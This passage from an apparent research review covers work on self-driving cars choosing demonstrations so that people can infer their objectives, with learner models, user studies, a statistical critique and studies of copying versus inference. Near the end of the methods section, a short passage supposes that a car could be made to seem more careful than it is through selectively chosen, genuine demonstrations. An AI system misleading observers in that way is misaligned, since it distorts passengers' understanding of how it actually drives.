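| 1 | −0.70 | −0.90 | −1.00 | −0.80 |
| 2 | −1.30 | −1.10 | −1.90 | −0.90 |
| 4 | −2.50 | −1.50 | −3.70 | −1.10 |

With c = 1, the car merges ahead in A and behind in B. An exact learner who sees it merge ahead in A eliminates c = 2 and c = 4, because a car with either value would have merged behind. The learner's belief in c = 1 rises from 1/4 to 1/2. After seeing the car merge behind in B, the learner also eliminates c = 0.5, and the belief in c = 1 rises to 1. On an empty road, the closeness is zero whatever the car does, so all four values produce the same trajectory and the learner's belief doesn't change.

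### Learners who tolerate near misses

The exact learner eliminates c = 2 in situation A over a difference of 0.2 points. A person might not notice so small a difference. Huang and colleagues therefore let the probability depend on how far the car's trajectory is from the one it would have taken with weights θ. Write ξ^θ for that second trajectory and d(ξ^θ, ξ*) for the distance between the two. The observer can use the distance in either of two ways:

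- Deterministic effect: P(ξ* | θ) ∝ 1 if d(ξ^θ, ξ*) ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise.
- Probabilistic effect: P(ξ* | θ) ∝ exp(−λ · d(ξ^θ, ξ*)).

The deterministic learner keeps a list of objectives the car might have and removes one only when the car's behavior differs from that objective's prediction by more than a tolerance, τ (tau). The probabilistic learner never removes an objective, but lowers its probability more the further its prediction was from what the car did, at a rate set by λ (lambda). If an objective's predictions are slightly wrong ten times in a row, the deterministic learner still treats it as equal to the true one, while the probabilistic learner gives it a probability close to zero.

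The distance itself can represent three different human limitations. The reward-based distance is the number of points that the observed trajectory loses under θ, compared with the best one:

d(ξ^θ, ξ*) = θ · φ(ξ^θ) − θ · φ(ξ*)

This distance describes a person who has trouble comparing the total scores of two trajectories. The exact learner is the special case that combines this distance with the deterministic effect and τ = 0.

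The Euclidean distance ignores scores and measures how far apart the two paths are on the road, averaged over T moments in time:

d(ξ^θ, ξ*) = (1/T) Σ ‖s^θ(t) − s*(t)‖

Here s(t) is the car's position at time t. This describes a person who cannot tell apart two trajectories that look alike. Huang cites research in which this kind of distance roughly matches how similar people judge things like object locations to be. All the trajectories in the study last equally long; otherwise, the method would first have to line them up in time.

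The strategy-based distance is even cruder. A strategy is a type of trajectory, such as merging ahead or merging behind. The distance is zero if both trajectories follow the same strategy and infinite if they don't, which describes a person who notices only the type of manoeuvre. The deterministic and probabilistic effects are equivalent with this distance, so the six combinations of two effects and three distances give only five different learners.

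The choice of distance matters most when two very different manoeuvres score almost the same. In situation A, a car with c = 2 would have merged behind, far from the path the observer saw, but merging ahead would have scored only 0.2 points lower. The reward-based learner therefore still finds c = 2 fairly plausible, while a learner that compares positions on the road has good reason to doubt it. Conversely, when a car squeezes past another with one metre less to spare, its path barely changes, but its score may change a great deal if closeness carries a large weight.

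Unlike the other distances, the reward-based distance depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight doubles the distance without changing the car's behaviour, so a reward-based learner with a fixed τ or λ more readily discounts candidates with large weights. The merging example avoids this because the weight on delay is always 1.

With λ = 5, the probabilistic reward-based learner keeps full weight on c = 0.5 and c = 1 after situation A, because merging ahead is optimal for both. Merging ahead falls 0.2 points short of the best achievable reward for c = 2, which multiplies that candidate's weight by exp(−1), or 0.37, and a full point short for c = 4, which multiplies its weight by exp(−5), or 0.007. Belief in c = 1 is now 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.37 + 0.007) = 0.42. In situation B, only c = 0.5 loses weight, again by a factor of 0.37, and belief in c = 1 rises to 0.57. The learner still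 gives 0.5 and 2 a probability of 0.21 each, and 4 less than half a percent. An empty road doesn't change this learner's beliefs either, because every candidate predicts the same trajectory and all the distances are zero.

The strategy-based learner goes from 1/4 to 1/2 to 1, like the exact one, but only because each strategy in this example contains a single trajectory. On a real road, a car can merge ahead in countless slightly different ways, which the strategy-based learner treats as the same and the exact learner treats as distinct.

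### The link with maximum-entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had reached the formula for the probabilistic reward-based learner by another route. They wanted to learn the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from more than 100,000 miles of GPS records. Real drivers don't always take the best route, so the learner has to allow for noise. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average features of the recorded trips. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with maximum entropy, which means that it spreads probability as evenly as it can while still matching those averages. It turns out to be

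P(ξ | θ) = exp(θ · φ(ξ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) adds up the numerator for every possible route, so that the probabilities sum to one. Routes with equal scores are equally likely, and each additional point makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

To see the connection, split the probabilistic reward-based formula into two parts:

exp(−λ · d(ξ^θ, ξ*)) = exp(λ θ · φ(ξ*)) / exp(λ θ · φ(ξ^θ))

The denominator depends on θ but not on which trajectory the car showed, so it cancels when the observer rescales the probabilities of all the trajectories to sum to one. This leaves the maximum-entropy formula, with λ multiplying the weights. The arithmetic is the same as in the work of Ziebart and colleagues, but they attribute the noise to the driver, who sometimes picks a worse route, while Huang and colleagues assume a perfect driver and a noisy observer.

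The match is exact only with the rescaling, which Huang and colleagues left out of their experiments because it made very little difference. In the merging example, the rescaled learner's belief in c = 1 goes to 0.39 and then 0.51, instead of 0.42 and 0.57. This learner accounts for how strongly each candidate prefers the observed trajectory. A car with c = 0.5 prefers merging ahead in A by 0.4 points and a car with c = 1 by only 0.2, so the merge is slightly better evidence for c = 0.5.

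Both formulas assign probabilities to whole trajectories. The Bayesian IRL described earlier assigns them to single actions, which can distort the comparison between routes. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two points, two of which begin with the same road. A learner who reasons one action at a time splits the probability evenly at the first junction, giving 50% to the third route and 25% to each of the two that share a road. A learner who compares whole trajectories gives each route a third. Huang cites this distortion as a reason for scoring whole trajectories.

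### Choosing the environments

The driving simulator in the study has 21,216 environments, from which it is possible to draw more than 10³⁶ different sets of ten. Instead of searching through them, the car chooses greedily:

1. For every environment, find the optimal trajectory under θ* and calculate how strongly the learner would believe in θ* after seeing it.
2. Add the environment with the highest result to the lesson.
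3. Update the learner's belief in every candidate, and start again.

The selection stops after ten demonstrations, or earlier if no environment would raise the learner's belief. In the merging example, the probabilistic learner's belief in c = 1 would be 0.42 after situation A, 0.30 after B and 0.25 after an empty road. The car therefore shows A first and then B. Showing both again would raise the belief from 0.57 to 0.79, whereas the exact learner would gain nothing from the repetition.

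Greedy selection comes with a guarantee when the quantity it increases is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns. Adding a demonstration to a lesson never gains more than adding it to a shorter part of the same lesson. For a deterministic learner, the number of eliminated candidates is submodular because a demonstration rules out the same candidates whenever it is shown, and later in the lesson some of them may already have been eliminated. If the prior is uniform, the learner's belief in θ* is 1 divided by the number of candidates left, so the environment that eliminates the most candidates also raises that belief the most.

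The learner's belief in θ* does not have diminishing returns. For the exact learner in the merging example, situation B raises the belief by 1/12 (from 1/4 to 1/3) if it comes first, but by 1/2 if it comes after A. The 2017 paper attributed diminishing returns to a quantity that equals this belief minus one. Huang restated the argument in the thesis for the number of eliminated candidates, which does have diminishing returns.

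This difference limits how useful the guarantee is. As with other covering problems, greedy selection is guaranteed to eliminate at least 63% as many candidates as the best lesson of the same length. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates, and the best ten demonstrations would eliminate all 999 wrong ones. Greedy selection would then be guaranteed to eliminate at least 632. If it eliminated only that many, the learner would have 368 candidates left and would give the right one a probability of only 0.3%. Greedy selection may do far better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that the learner will end up knowing the objective.

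Huang and colleagues claim the guarantee only for deterministic learners, but an earlier result extends it to a randomized learner. In *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014) chose example images to teach online workers tasks such as telling butterflies from moths. Their model learner holds one hypothesis until an example contradicts it, then jumps at random to another, favoring hypotheses that agree better with the examples so far. A parameter α controls how much a contradiction counts, and as α goes to infinity, the model becomes Goldman and Kearns's strict learner. Singla and colleagues found that lessons designed for that strict learner were brittle in practice.

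Their proof uses each hypothesis's weight before rescaling, which is its prior multiplied by the factors from all the examples. The total weight that a lesson removes from wrong hypotheses has diminishing returns, even when no hypothesis's weight reaches zero. The same reasoning applies to the probabilistic learners in the driving study, as long as they don't rescale trajectory probabilities. The true objective always predicts the car's trajectory exactly, so its weight never changes, and belief in it rises only when the other candidates lose weight. Each demonstration multiplies a wrong candidate's weight by a fixed factor, so it removes less when less weight remains.

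### Setting τ and λ without human data

The tolerance τ and the rate λ determine how much the learner can learn from the demonstrations. For the deterministic reward-based learner in the merging example, any τ below 0.2 gives the same result as exact inference. With τ = 0.5, the learner eliminates only c = 4, and its belief in c = 1 stops at 1/3 however often the car repeats the two merges. With τ = 2, it eliminates nothing. λ works in the opposite direction, so a large value makes the learner strict and a value close to zero makes it unteachable.

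Huang and colleagues had no data on people to estimate these numbers from, so they relied on their expectations of how people learn. People can learn from demonstrations, which rules out a very large τ. They are also inexact, which rules out a very small τ, and so they should benefit from several demonstrations. For each learner, the researchers tried eleven values, the powers of ten from 0.00001 to 100,000. They kept the values for which the belief in θ* rose by at least 0.1 between the first and last demonstrations, then chose the one that produced the most distinct demonstrations.

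This is a sensible way to start, but it means the length of the lessons isn't a finding. The approximate learners need several demonstrations partly because the researchers chose parameter values that produce that result.

### The driving simulator

Each environment is a stretch of three-lane highway with the self-driving car and one other car. The self-driving car always starts in the middle lane at the same speed, and its goal is either to merge into the right lane or to drive forward. The other car can start in any of the three lanes, at one of eight distances ahead or eight behind, and at one of 13 speeds. It then either holds its speed or changes to one of four final speeds, by accelerating or braking for one of four lengths of time, which makes 17 possibilities. This gives 2 × 3 × 16 × 13 × 17 = 21,216 environments. The self-driving car moves according to a standard simplified model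 of steering, in which it controls its acceleration and how fast it turns the wheel.

The environments fall into four classes, each with two strategies:

| Class | Situation | Strategies | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | The car must merge right, and the other car is in the right lane | Speed up and merge ahead, or slow down and merge behind | 3,536 |
| Braking | The car must drive forward, and the other car is in front of it | Stay behind, or change lanes and pass | 1,768 |
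| Tailgating | The car must drive forward, and the other car is behind it | Change lanes, or speed up to keep a safe distance | 1,768 |
| Other | The other car is not in the way | Merge right, or drive forward | 14,144 |

Two thirds of the environments are in the last class, the simulator's version of the empty highway.

The objective has five features, all of which count against the car:

| Feature | What it measures | Weight in θ* |
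|---|---|---|
| Closeness | How near the car is to the other car | −64 |
| Acceleration | Changes in speed, squared | −0.1 |
| Speed | Difference from the initial speed, squared | −1 |
| Turning | Difference from the initial heading | −0.1 |
| Goal | Remaining distance to the goal | −0.5 |

Closeness follows a bell-shaped curve centred on the other car and stretched along its direction of travel, so driving a given distance behind it counts as closer than driving the same distance to its side. The researchers rescaled the other four features to run from 0 to 1, but not closeness, so the −64 doesn't mean closeness matters 64 times as much as speed. They describe the resulting car as not overly cautious about staying away from others. It merges ahead in some environments and behind in others, like the car with c = 1.

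The learner's candidates are 1,000 sets of weights, drawn at random and equally likely at the start. Huang worked out in advance what a car with each set would do in every environment, which comes to about 21 million trajectories. After that, choosing a lesson for one approximate learner took less than a minute, including the search for τ or λ.

### Lessons for simulated learners

Before testing the lessons on people, Huang and colleagues tested them on simulated learners that follow the models perfectly. They generated one lesson for each of the five approximate learners, one for the exact learner and one from random environments. They then gave every lesson to every learner and recorded the learner's final belief in θ*.

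The algorithm teaches the exact learner with a single demonstration. It found an environment in which every wrong candidate objective would have produced at least slightly different driving from the true one. This is possible because the road is continuous. In a grid world, a small change in the weights usually leaves the robot's route unchanged, but on a road it can shift the path by a few centimetres. An exact learner can rule out wrong candidates from differences that small, but a passenger wouldn't see them.

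The exact learner became certain of the right objective after every lesson, even the random one. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the exact model doesn't describe people, since what people learn probably depends on what they see. The approximate learners were much more sensitive to the choice of lesson. Each did best with the lesson designed for it, as expected, and all of them learned very little from the random lesson.

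A car that doesn't know what kind of learner its passenger is needs a lesson that works for several kinds. The lessons designed for the two Euclidean learners, deterministic and probabilistic, were the most robust, as they also worked reasonably well for learners who judged by reward or by strategy. This shows something about how the learner models relate to each other, but not yet which is most like a person.

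Huang and colleagues' 2019 journal version added an analysis, detailed in Huang's thesis, of what happens when the car is wrong about its learner. In one test, the learners had the kind of effect and distance the car assumed, but were twice or half as tolerant. With the more tolerant learners, every lesson failed, and belief in θ* stayed close to zero. With the stricter learners, the lessons designed for reward-based or Euclidean learners worked well, but the random lesson and the single demonstration still failed.

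These results suggest that the lessons are sensitive to the choice of τ and λ. An error by a factor of two in the wrong direction was enough to ruin a lesson, and the researchers had tried values a factor of ten apart. It is safer to underestimate how perceptive the passenger is than to overestimate it.

### What the method takes for granted

The learner models allow for human error in judging trajectories, but they assume that the observer knows exactly which features matter. Huang tested this assumption with simulated learners who ignored either acceleration or turning, and the lessons became much less effective. For the learners who ignored acceleration, half of the demonstrations showed a trajectory that wasn't optimal under the remaining features, and in 21% the strategy also differed from the optimal one. For those who ignored turning, the figures were 50% and 14%. The exact learner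 was affected most. It eliminated the correct candidate along with the others because the trajectories it saw were not perfectly optimal under the correct trade-offs between the features it considered.

Learners who considered a feature that isn't in the car's objective did as well as those who knew the right features. But the test counted any candidate as correct if it had the right trade-offs among the shared features, whatever weight it gave the extra one. A real passenger who wrongly believed that the car's objective penalizes turning could pass this test and still mispredict a lane change.

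The objective must also be a weighted sum of the features, with the same weights in every environment. Complicated features can make up for this simple form, but they make the observer's task harder. If the designer turns an elaborate calculation about other drivers' intentions into a feature, the sum stays linear, but a passenger is much less likely to have the same feature in mind.

The car has to behave optimally under its objective. Huang points out that this excludes many robots that learned their behaviour by imitation or by trial and error, because that behaviour isn't guaranteed to be optimal under any objective. An observer who assumed it was could infer trade-offs that the robot doesn't consistently make. The car also has to be able to choose its environments. Staging these traffic situations on a real road would be impractical, so Huang suggests that the lesson may have to take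 place in a simulator before the passenger's first ride.

Finally, the method assumes a cooperative teacher. The car selects demonstrations to raise belief in its true weights, and the observer takes each one at face value. The same algorithm would work just as well for a manufacturer that wanted its car to seem more careful than it is. The car with c = 1 could show only situations like B, where it brakes and merges behind, and every demonstration would be genuine and optimal. An exact learner would correctly eliminate c = 0.5 and consider 1, 2 and 4 equally likely. The probability it gives to the car merging behind in situation A would then rise from one half to two thirds, even though the car merges ahead there.

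## What people learned about the simulated car

Huang and colleagues ran three online studies with 287 participants to find out which lessons work on people. They recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Participants watched videos of the car's demonstrations one at a time, in the order the algorithm had selected them, and then predicted how the same car would drive in new situations. At the end, they had to name the car's two possible goals, merging right and driving forward. The researchers dropped the 45 people who got this wrong.

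| Study | Lessons | Recruited | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | One for each of the five approximate learners and one for the exact learner | 191 | 161 |
| Second | Random environments | 33 | 28 |
| Third | Two lessons that cover every strategy, one chosen with a learner model and one at random | 63 | 53 |

Each participant saw only one lesson, because two lessons about the same objective would have interfered with each other. The nine groups therefore had about 27 people each.

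### The test

Few people could write down the car's weights, and people find it hard to drive in somebody else's style, so Huang and colleagues tested whether participants could recognise what the car would do. After the lesson, each participant saw six new situations, two each of merging, braking and tailgating. The car's best strategy differed between the two situations in each pair. For example, it merged ahead of the other car in one merging situation and behind it in the other. Each situation had four possible trajectories, two for each strategy. Participants picked the one that best matched the car's driving style and rated how closely each one matched it from 1 to 7.

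The researchers combined the choice and the confidence rating into one score. A correct answer adds the participant's confidence rating and a wrong answer subtracts it, so a mistake lowers the score less if the participant was unsure. Someone who guesses every time with a confidence of 4 will be right on a quarter of the tests and average −2. Huang and colleagues plot the group averages on a scale from −2.5 to 1.5, so even the best group was far below the maximum of 7. A participant who always reported a confidence of 5 would average 1.5 by getting 65% of the answers right.

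For the test, the researchers looked for situations in which the car could drive in many different ways. The wrong options had to score clearly worse than the right one under the car's true objective, so that participants would not have to distinguish between four very similar trajectories. Scores still depend heavily on getting the strategy right. A participant who does so and then guesses between the two remaining trajectories will be right half the time, while one who gets the strategy wrong can't choose the right trajectory.

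### Which learner model taught best

The lessons ranged from one demonstration, for the exact learner, to eight, but longer lessons didn't lead to better predictions. The correlation between the number of demonstrations and the scores was 0.03, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the examples matters more than their quantity. However, the lessons also differed in the situations they contained, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a car added demonstrations to the same lesson.

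The researchers found weak evidence that the model learner's way of measuring distance between trajectories affected how well participants did (F(2, 163) = 2.69, p = 0.07). If the choice of distance had no effect, differences at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% threshold for significance. Participants did best after lessons for Euclidean learners, which compare positions on the road, and worst after lessons for reward-based learners, which compare total scores. It made no clear difference whether the model learner eliminated objectives or only lowered their probability.

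Huang and colleagues suggest that people still consider an objective possible when the path it predicts looks like the one they saw, regardless of how the two paths would score. They also think people notice differences within a strategy. For example, merging just behind another car gives a different impression from merging behind it with plenty of room.

The best single lesson was the one for the deterministic Euclidean learner, which eliminates objectives outright. People who saw it scored significantly higher than people who saw the exact learner's lesson (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. Huang and colleagues therefore conclude that including human error in the learner model helps, but only if it is the right kind of error.

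The exact learner's lesson is easy to beat because its one demonstration can show only one of the car's eight strategies and relies on differences too small for a passenger to see. Without a planned lesson, a passenger would watch the car in whatever traffic it met, and the second study tested this with a lesson of eight random environments. The Euclidean lesson did better than the random one, but not significantly (p = 0.23). The exact learner's lesson seemed to do worse than the random one.

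All 28 people in the random group saw the same eight environments, so the result could depend on which eight they were. To avoid an unusually good or bad draw, the researchers generated 1,000 random lessons, ranked them by how strongly the exact learner would believe in the true objective afterwards, and used the middle one. This was a weak safeguard because the exact learner became certain of the true objective after the chosen lesson. Nothing can rank above certainty, so at least half of the lessons must have tied for first place, and the ranking could not be used to identify which of those would be more useful to a person.

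The random lessons were also short, with only eight environments each. Only a third of the simulator's environments involve any interaction with the other car, so a random lesson contains fewer than three such environments on average. Huang writes that a passenger might need hours or even days of riding in a car to get to know how it drives, and no group in these studies watched for that long.

### People who saw only one strategy

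Looking more closely at the answers, Huang and colleagues found that participants tended to do well on a test if their lesson had included an example of the strategy the test called for. If the lesson had shown only the other strategy for that kind of situation, participants did worse than if it had shown neither. For example, those who had seen the car merge ahead but never behind tended to think it always merged ahead.

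The test format helps explain why seeing one strategy could be worse than seeing none. When the car merges behind, someone with no idea what it will do has a one in four chance of picking the right trajectory. Someone who is sure that it merges ahead will pick one of the two wrong trajectories that do so, probably with high confidence. If both always reported a confidence of 5, the first person would average −2.5 on such tests and the second −5.

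To measure the pattern, the researchers counted the "helpful" demonstrations for each strategy. If the lesson shows the strategy at least once, the count is the number of times it does so. If not, the count is minus the number of times the lesson shows the opposite strategy. For merging, this works out as follows:

| Merging demonstrations in the lesson | Count for merging ahead | Count for merging behind |
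|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Two ahead | 2 | −2 |
| Two ahead, one behind | 2 | 1 |

The correlation between this count and the confidence score was 0.83 (p = 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹), compared with 0.03 for the total number of demonstrations.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. It relates the count to each group's average score on each test, and the p value is consistent with a sample of 42 such averages, from seven groups and six tests. Averaging smooths out the differences between people, so the count would predict one person's answers much less well. The calculation also treats the 42 averages as independent, although each group contributed six of them. Finally, Huang and colleagues defined the count after noticing the pattern in the same data. The count describes that pattern well, but the correlation doesn't show whether the pattern would hold for new people.

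The pattern also doesn't prove that people were failing to infer an objective, because an ideal learner can make the same mistake. In the previous section's merging example, the weight on closeness, c, is 0.5, 1, 2 or 4, and its true value is 1. Under three of these four candidates, the car merges behind in situation B, so before any demonstration the learner gives the right answer a probability of 75%. After seeing the car merge ahead in situation A, an ideal learner eliminates 2 and 4. Of the two remaining candidates, only c = 1 leads the car to merge behind in B, so the probability of the right answer falls to 50%. The learner now knows more about the car's objective but predicts the opposite strategy less well. A second demonstration, in B, would correct this. A lesson chosen to increase the learner's belief in the true objective should eventually correct it too, but people seem to have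 needed an example of each strategy.

### Adding coverage to the lesson

Huang and colleagues responded by adding a term to the rule for choosing demonstrations. The car now tries to

maximise P(θ* | ξ₁*, …, ξₙ*) + ν × (number of different strategies shown)

The first term is the learner's belief in the true weights, as before. The second rewards coverage, and ν (nu) controls how much it counts. The car chooses in two stages:

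1. At first ν is zero, so the car picks the demonstrations that raise the learner's belief the most.
2. When no further demonstration would raise the belief by more than a small amount, ν becomes positive, and the car adds demonstrations of strategies that are still missing.

The car may use a missing strategy in thousands of environments. The algorithm picks the environment that most increases the learner's belief in the car's true objective, so the added demonstrations are informative as well as new.

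The third study tested two lessons with coverage. One started from the lesson for the deterministic Euclidean learner and added the missing strategies. The other used no learner model and took one random environment for each of the eight strategies. Huang and colleagues compared the groups that saw these lessons with the earlier groups that had seen the Euclidean lesson and the random lesson without coverage.

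People who saw the Euclidean lesson with coverage had the highest average of the four groups. It was the only lesson whose scores were significantly higher than those of the random lesson:

| Comparison of confidence scores | p |
|---|---|
| Euclidean lesson vs exact learner's lesson | 0.025 |
| Euclidean lesson vs random lesson | 0.23 |
| Random lesson with coverage vs random lesson | 0.159 |
| Euclidean lesson with coverage vs random lesson | 0.049 |

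Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that coverage and the learner model are both useful, since neither was enough on its own to beat the random lesson. But if one lesson does significantly better than the random lesson and another doesn't, that doesn't show that the two differ from each other. The direct test of whether the learner model adds anything to coverage is to compare the two lessons with coverage, and the researchers don't report that comparison. Their analysis of all four groups included the learner model as a factor, but they give results only for coverage and for the interaction between coverage and the learner model, which was not significant.

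The test situations also favoured coverage, because each of the six called for a different strategy and the lessons with coverage showed all six strategies. In real traffic, a car might merge ahead nine times out of ten, so a passenger who always expected it to would usually be right. The exceptions may still matter most, since sudden braking will surprise a passenger who has only seen the car merge ahead.

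### How strong the evidence is

The result that supports the main hypothesis, p = 0.025, comes from comparing the exact learner's lesson with the best of five others. Huang and colleagues had deliberately left open which approximate model would work, and they picked the winner after seeing the scores. With more lessons to pick from, it is more likely that one will do well by luck. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p value by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.125. This correction is strict, and the researchers had some reason to expect a Euclidean model to win, since the Euclidean lessons had also suited the widest range of simulated learners, but they had not named it as their prediction.

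The result for coverage is more fragile. At p = 0.049, it would not remain significant after a correction for even two comparisons, and the researchers compared three lessons with the same random group. If those 28 people did unusually badly, all three lessons would look better than they are. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the multiple comparisons, calling the improvement significant "modulo compensating for multiple hypotheses". In the result's favour, they hypothesised that coverage would help before they ran the third study, and they showed the new lessons to new participants. But they did not assign people at random among all four groups, since two of the groups came from the earlier studies.

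Two of the printed statistics also don't match. For the effect of coverage across the four groups, Huang and colleagues report F(1, 107) = 1.82 and p = 0.07, but that F value corresponds to a p value of about 0.18. They probably printed a t value as an F value, since a t value of 1.82 would give p = 0.07. F is the square of t in a comparison like this, so the correct F would then be about 3.31. The overall effect of coverage is not significant either way, but if the printed F value is right, there is hardly any evidence for it.

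The 163 in F(2, 163), the result for the choice of distance, is also puzzling. If each person contributes one score, this number has to be smaller than the number of people in the analysis. But the first study kept only 161 people, and some of them had seen the exact learner's lesson, which was not part of this comparison. One possible explanation is that some people were counted twice, which would make the sample look larger than it was. The design crossed two kinds of effect with three distances, but the two strategy-based models are identical, so one group of people may have filled two of the six cells.

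Huang's thesis repeats the statistics unchanged, including F(1, 107) = 1.82, and describes no further user study. Its chapter on the car draws on both the 2017 paper and the 2019 journal version. The 2016 workshop abstract had already stated that coverage matters and that an algorithm could combine it with a model of a noisy learner. The abstract may well refer to some of the same experiments, so it doesn't count as a replication.

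With only 28 people in each of two groups, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for a lesson of a few short videos. The Euclidean lesson could therefore be moderately better than random driving without these studies showing it. The studies are better evidence about how people misjudge the car than about which algorithm teaches best, because the pattern with strategies appeared across several lessons.

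### Why inference alone fell short

Huang and colleagues conclude that a model based only on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) doesn't capture how people generalise from what they see, and they offer several explanations. People may learn the car's policy directly, by remembering what it did in similar situations. Other researchers tested this idea in 2018 and 2019. People may also infer an objective that depends on more features than the car's does, or one that changes between environments and so would be hard to apply to a new situation. Or they may reason in two steps, first deciding which strategy the car will use and then which trajectory it will follow within that strategy. In that case, they would need to see an example of every strategy before they could predict that the car would use it.

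In the thesis, Huang tests the first explanation against ratings from the user studies. Participants rated each of the four trajectories in a test, and Huang averaged the ratings from everyone who had seen the same lesson. A good model of human learning should assign high probabilities to the trajectories that people rated highly. The probabilities from the five approximate IRL models correlated only weakly with the ratings, at between 0.34 and 0.40.

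Huang then built a memory-based model. In a merging situation, it uses only the merging demonstrations. It gives zero probability to any strategy not demonstrated in such a situation, and among trajectories that follow a demonstrated strategy, it is meant to favour those closest to the demonstrations. (The printed formula uses distance itself as the measure of similarity, which would favour the trajectories furthest away, so it is probably a slip.) This model did about as well as the best IRL models, with a correlation of 0.40.

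A hybrid model takes the lower of the two predictions:

P(trajectory) ∝ min(prediction from the inferred objective, prediction from memory)

A person who reasons like this expects a trajectory only if it fits both the inferred objective and past experience. For example, suppose someone has seen the car merge ahead in situation A and must predict what it will do in B. Inference gives merging behind a probability of 50%, but memory gives it zero, so the hybrid model predicts that the person will rule it out and expect the car to merge ahead again. Participants tended to make this error. The model is less useful for people who have seen no merging at all, because memory then gives every trajectory a value of zero.

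The hybrid's correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.40 to 0.61, depending on which IRL model it included. Huang takes this as a sign that participants used both kinds of reasoning. The best version accounts for about 37% of the variation in the average ratings, compared with 16% for memory or inference alone, while the worst is no better than memory alone. Some improvement was to be expected, because Huang designed the memory model after the coverage finding and tested it on the studies that had produced that finding. The model also depends on hand-written rules for what counts as the same kind of situation and the same strategy.

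Another possible explanation is that participants did infer an objective but overlooked one of its features. In simulations with learners who ignored acceleration, the lesson for the deterministic Euclidean learner was most effective, as it had been with people. Huang suggests that the participants may have overlooked acceleration too, since they watched the car on a screen and couldn't feel it brake, as they would have in a realistic driving simulator with force feedback.

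## Do people infer objectives or copy actions? Studies of 2018 and 2019

The participants in the 2017 driving study tended to expect only the manoeuvres they had already seen the car make. People who copy from past cases would do this, but an ideal learner who infers the car's objective sometimes would too. The difference affects which demonstrations a robot should choose, because an observer who infers needs to see only the few situations that determine the weights, while one who copies needs an example of everything the robot does. In 2018 and 2019, researchers compared lessons for the two kinds of observer and also tried a way of choosing demonstrations that assumes nothing about how the observer learns.

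### The case for each account

The inference account treats understanding an action as planning in reverse. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) model an observer who works back from what an agent does to its goals and beliefs. The account's main strength is explaining how people can predict behaviour in situations they have never seen. In the same researchers' earlier model, *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), the observer assumes that the agent acts sensibly within its constraints, and so can predict what the agent will do when those constraints change.

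Behavioural evidence also supports inference. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, had people watch others play slot machines that dispensed food. The participants couldn't see which food came out, and some players had different tastes from their own. Copying a player with the opposite tastes leads to the wrong food, but somebody who works out what each machine dispenses can learn from any player. The participants' behaviour fitted a model of inference better than a model of simple copying.

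Copying requires much less knowledge than inferring an objective. An observer can do it without knowing the robot's objective, how its actions affect the world, or how to plan. Psychologists have long argued that people classify new objects by their similarity to remembered ones, and that they make some decisions from past experience without planning ahead. People may predict a robot's actions in the same way, by recalling the most similar case and expecting the same action.

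### A summary for each kind of learner

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, built one method of choosing demonstrations for each account. They call the result a policy summary, which is a small set of states together with the action that the policy takes in each. The teacher wants to

maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*) over all sets T of k state-action pairs

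Here π* is the true policy, M is the learner model, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that a learner modeled by M would predict after seeing the summary T. ρ measures how well the two policies match.

For the learner who infers, M is maximum-entropy IRL, and SCOT chooses the trajectories. Lage and colleagues changed SCOT to produce summaries of a fixed length. The changed version stops at the limit. If it covers all the constraints sooner, it fills the remaining space with random trajectories.

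For the learner who copies, M is a network of states where stronger links mean greater similarity. The learner predicts unknown actions by spreading the known ones along these links. Suppose a new patient's blood test has a similarity of 0.8 to a test after which the policy gave two drugs, and 0.2 to one after which it gave none. If the new test has no other links, the learner gives "two drugs" a score of 0.8 and predicts it. In a larger network, states with unknown actions also influence each other.

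Lage and colleagues adapted an active learning algorithm to choose the summary for this learner. Normally a learner uses such an algorithm to decide which example to ask about, without knowing the answer. Here the teacher knows what the policy does in every state, so it can try each possible addition to the summary and keep the one that leaves the learner with the fewest wrong predictions about the remaining states.

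The researchers first tested both summaries on both simulated learners in three tasks. One was a 9 × 9 grid with tiles of five colours, worth between −100 and 100 points. Another was a small Pac-Man maze with one piece of food and one ghost. The third was a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the policy uses six measurements from a patient to choose drug A, drug B, both or neither.

When each learner was given the summary meant for it, the learner that copies actions made more accurate predictions in Pac-Man and HIV treatment, while the learner that infers objectives was more accurate in the grid. Copying works poorly in the grid because this learner has the colours of a tile and its neighbours but not the route to a valuable tile further away.

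Learners usually predicted much worse from a summary made for the other kind of learner. With one pair of grid summaries, the learner that infers predicted 91% of the unseen actions correctly after SCOT's summary and 20% after the other one. The learner that copies got 63% right with its own summary and 24% with SCOT's. The mismatch mattered less in HIV treatment, where the learner that copies got 89% right with its own summary and 76% with SCOT's, and in Pac-Man, where the learner that infers did about equally well with either.

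### What 147 people did

Lage and colleagues then showed the summaries from the grid and the HIV simulator to 147 people online. Each person saw one summary, made three practice predictions and then predicted nine more actions with the summary still in view. People in the grid task saw the whole grid, with arrows for the policy's moves, while those in the HIV task saw bar charts of the six measurements, with the treatment written above each one. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements, so medical knowledge was no help.

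The table compares people with the simulated learners on the same nine questions. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time in the HIV task and 20% in the grid.

| Task | Summary designed for | Simulated learner who copies | Simulated learner who infers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Copying | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV treatment | Inferring | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | Copying | 78% | 22% | 38% |
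| Grid | Inferring | 11% | 100% | 37% |

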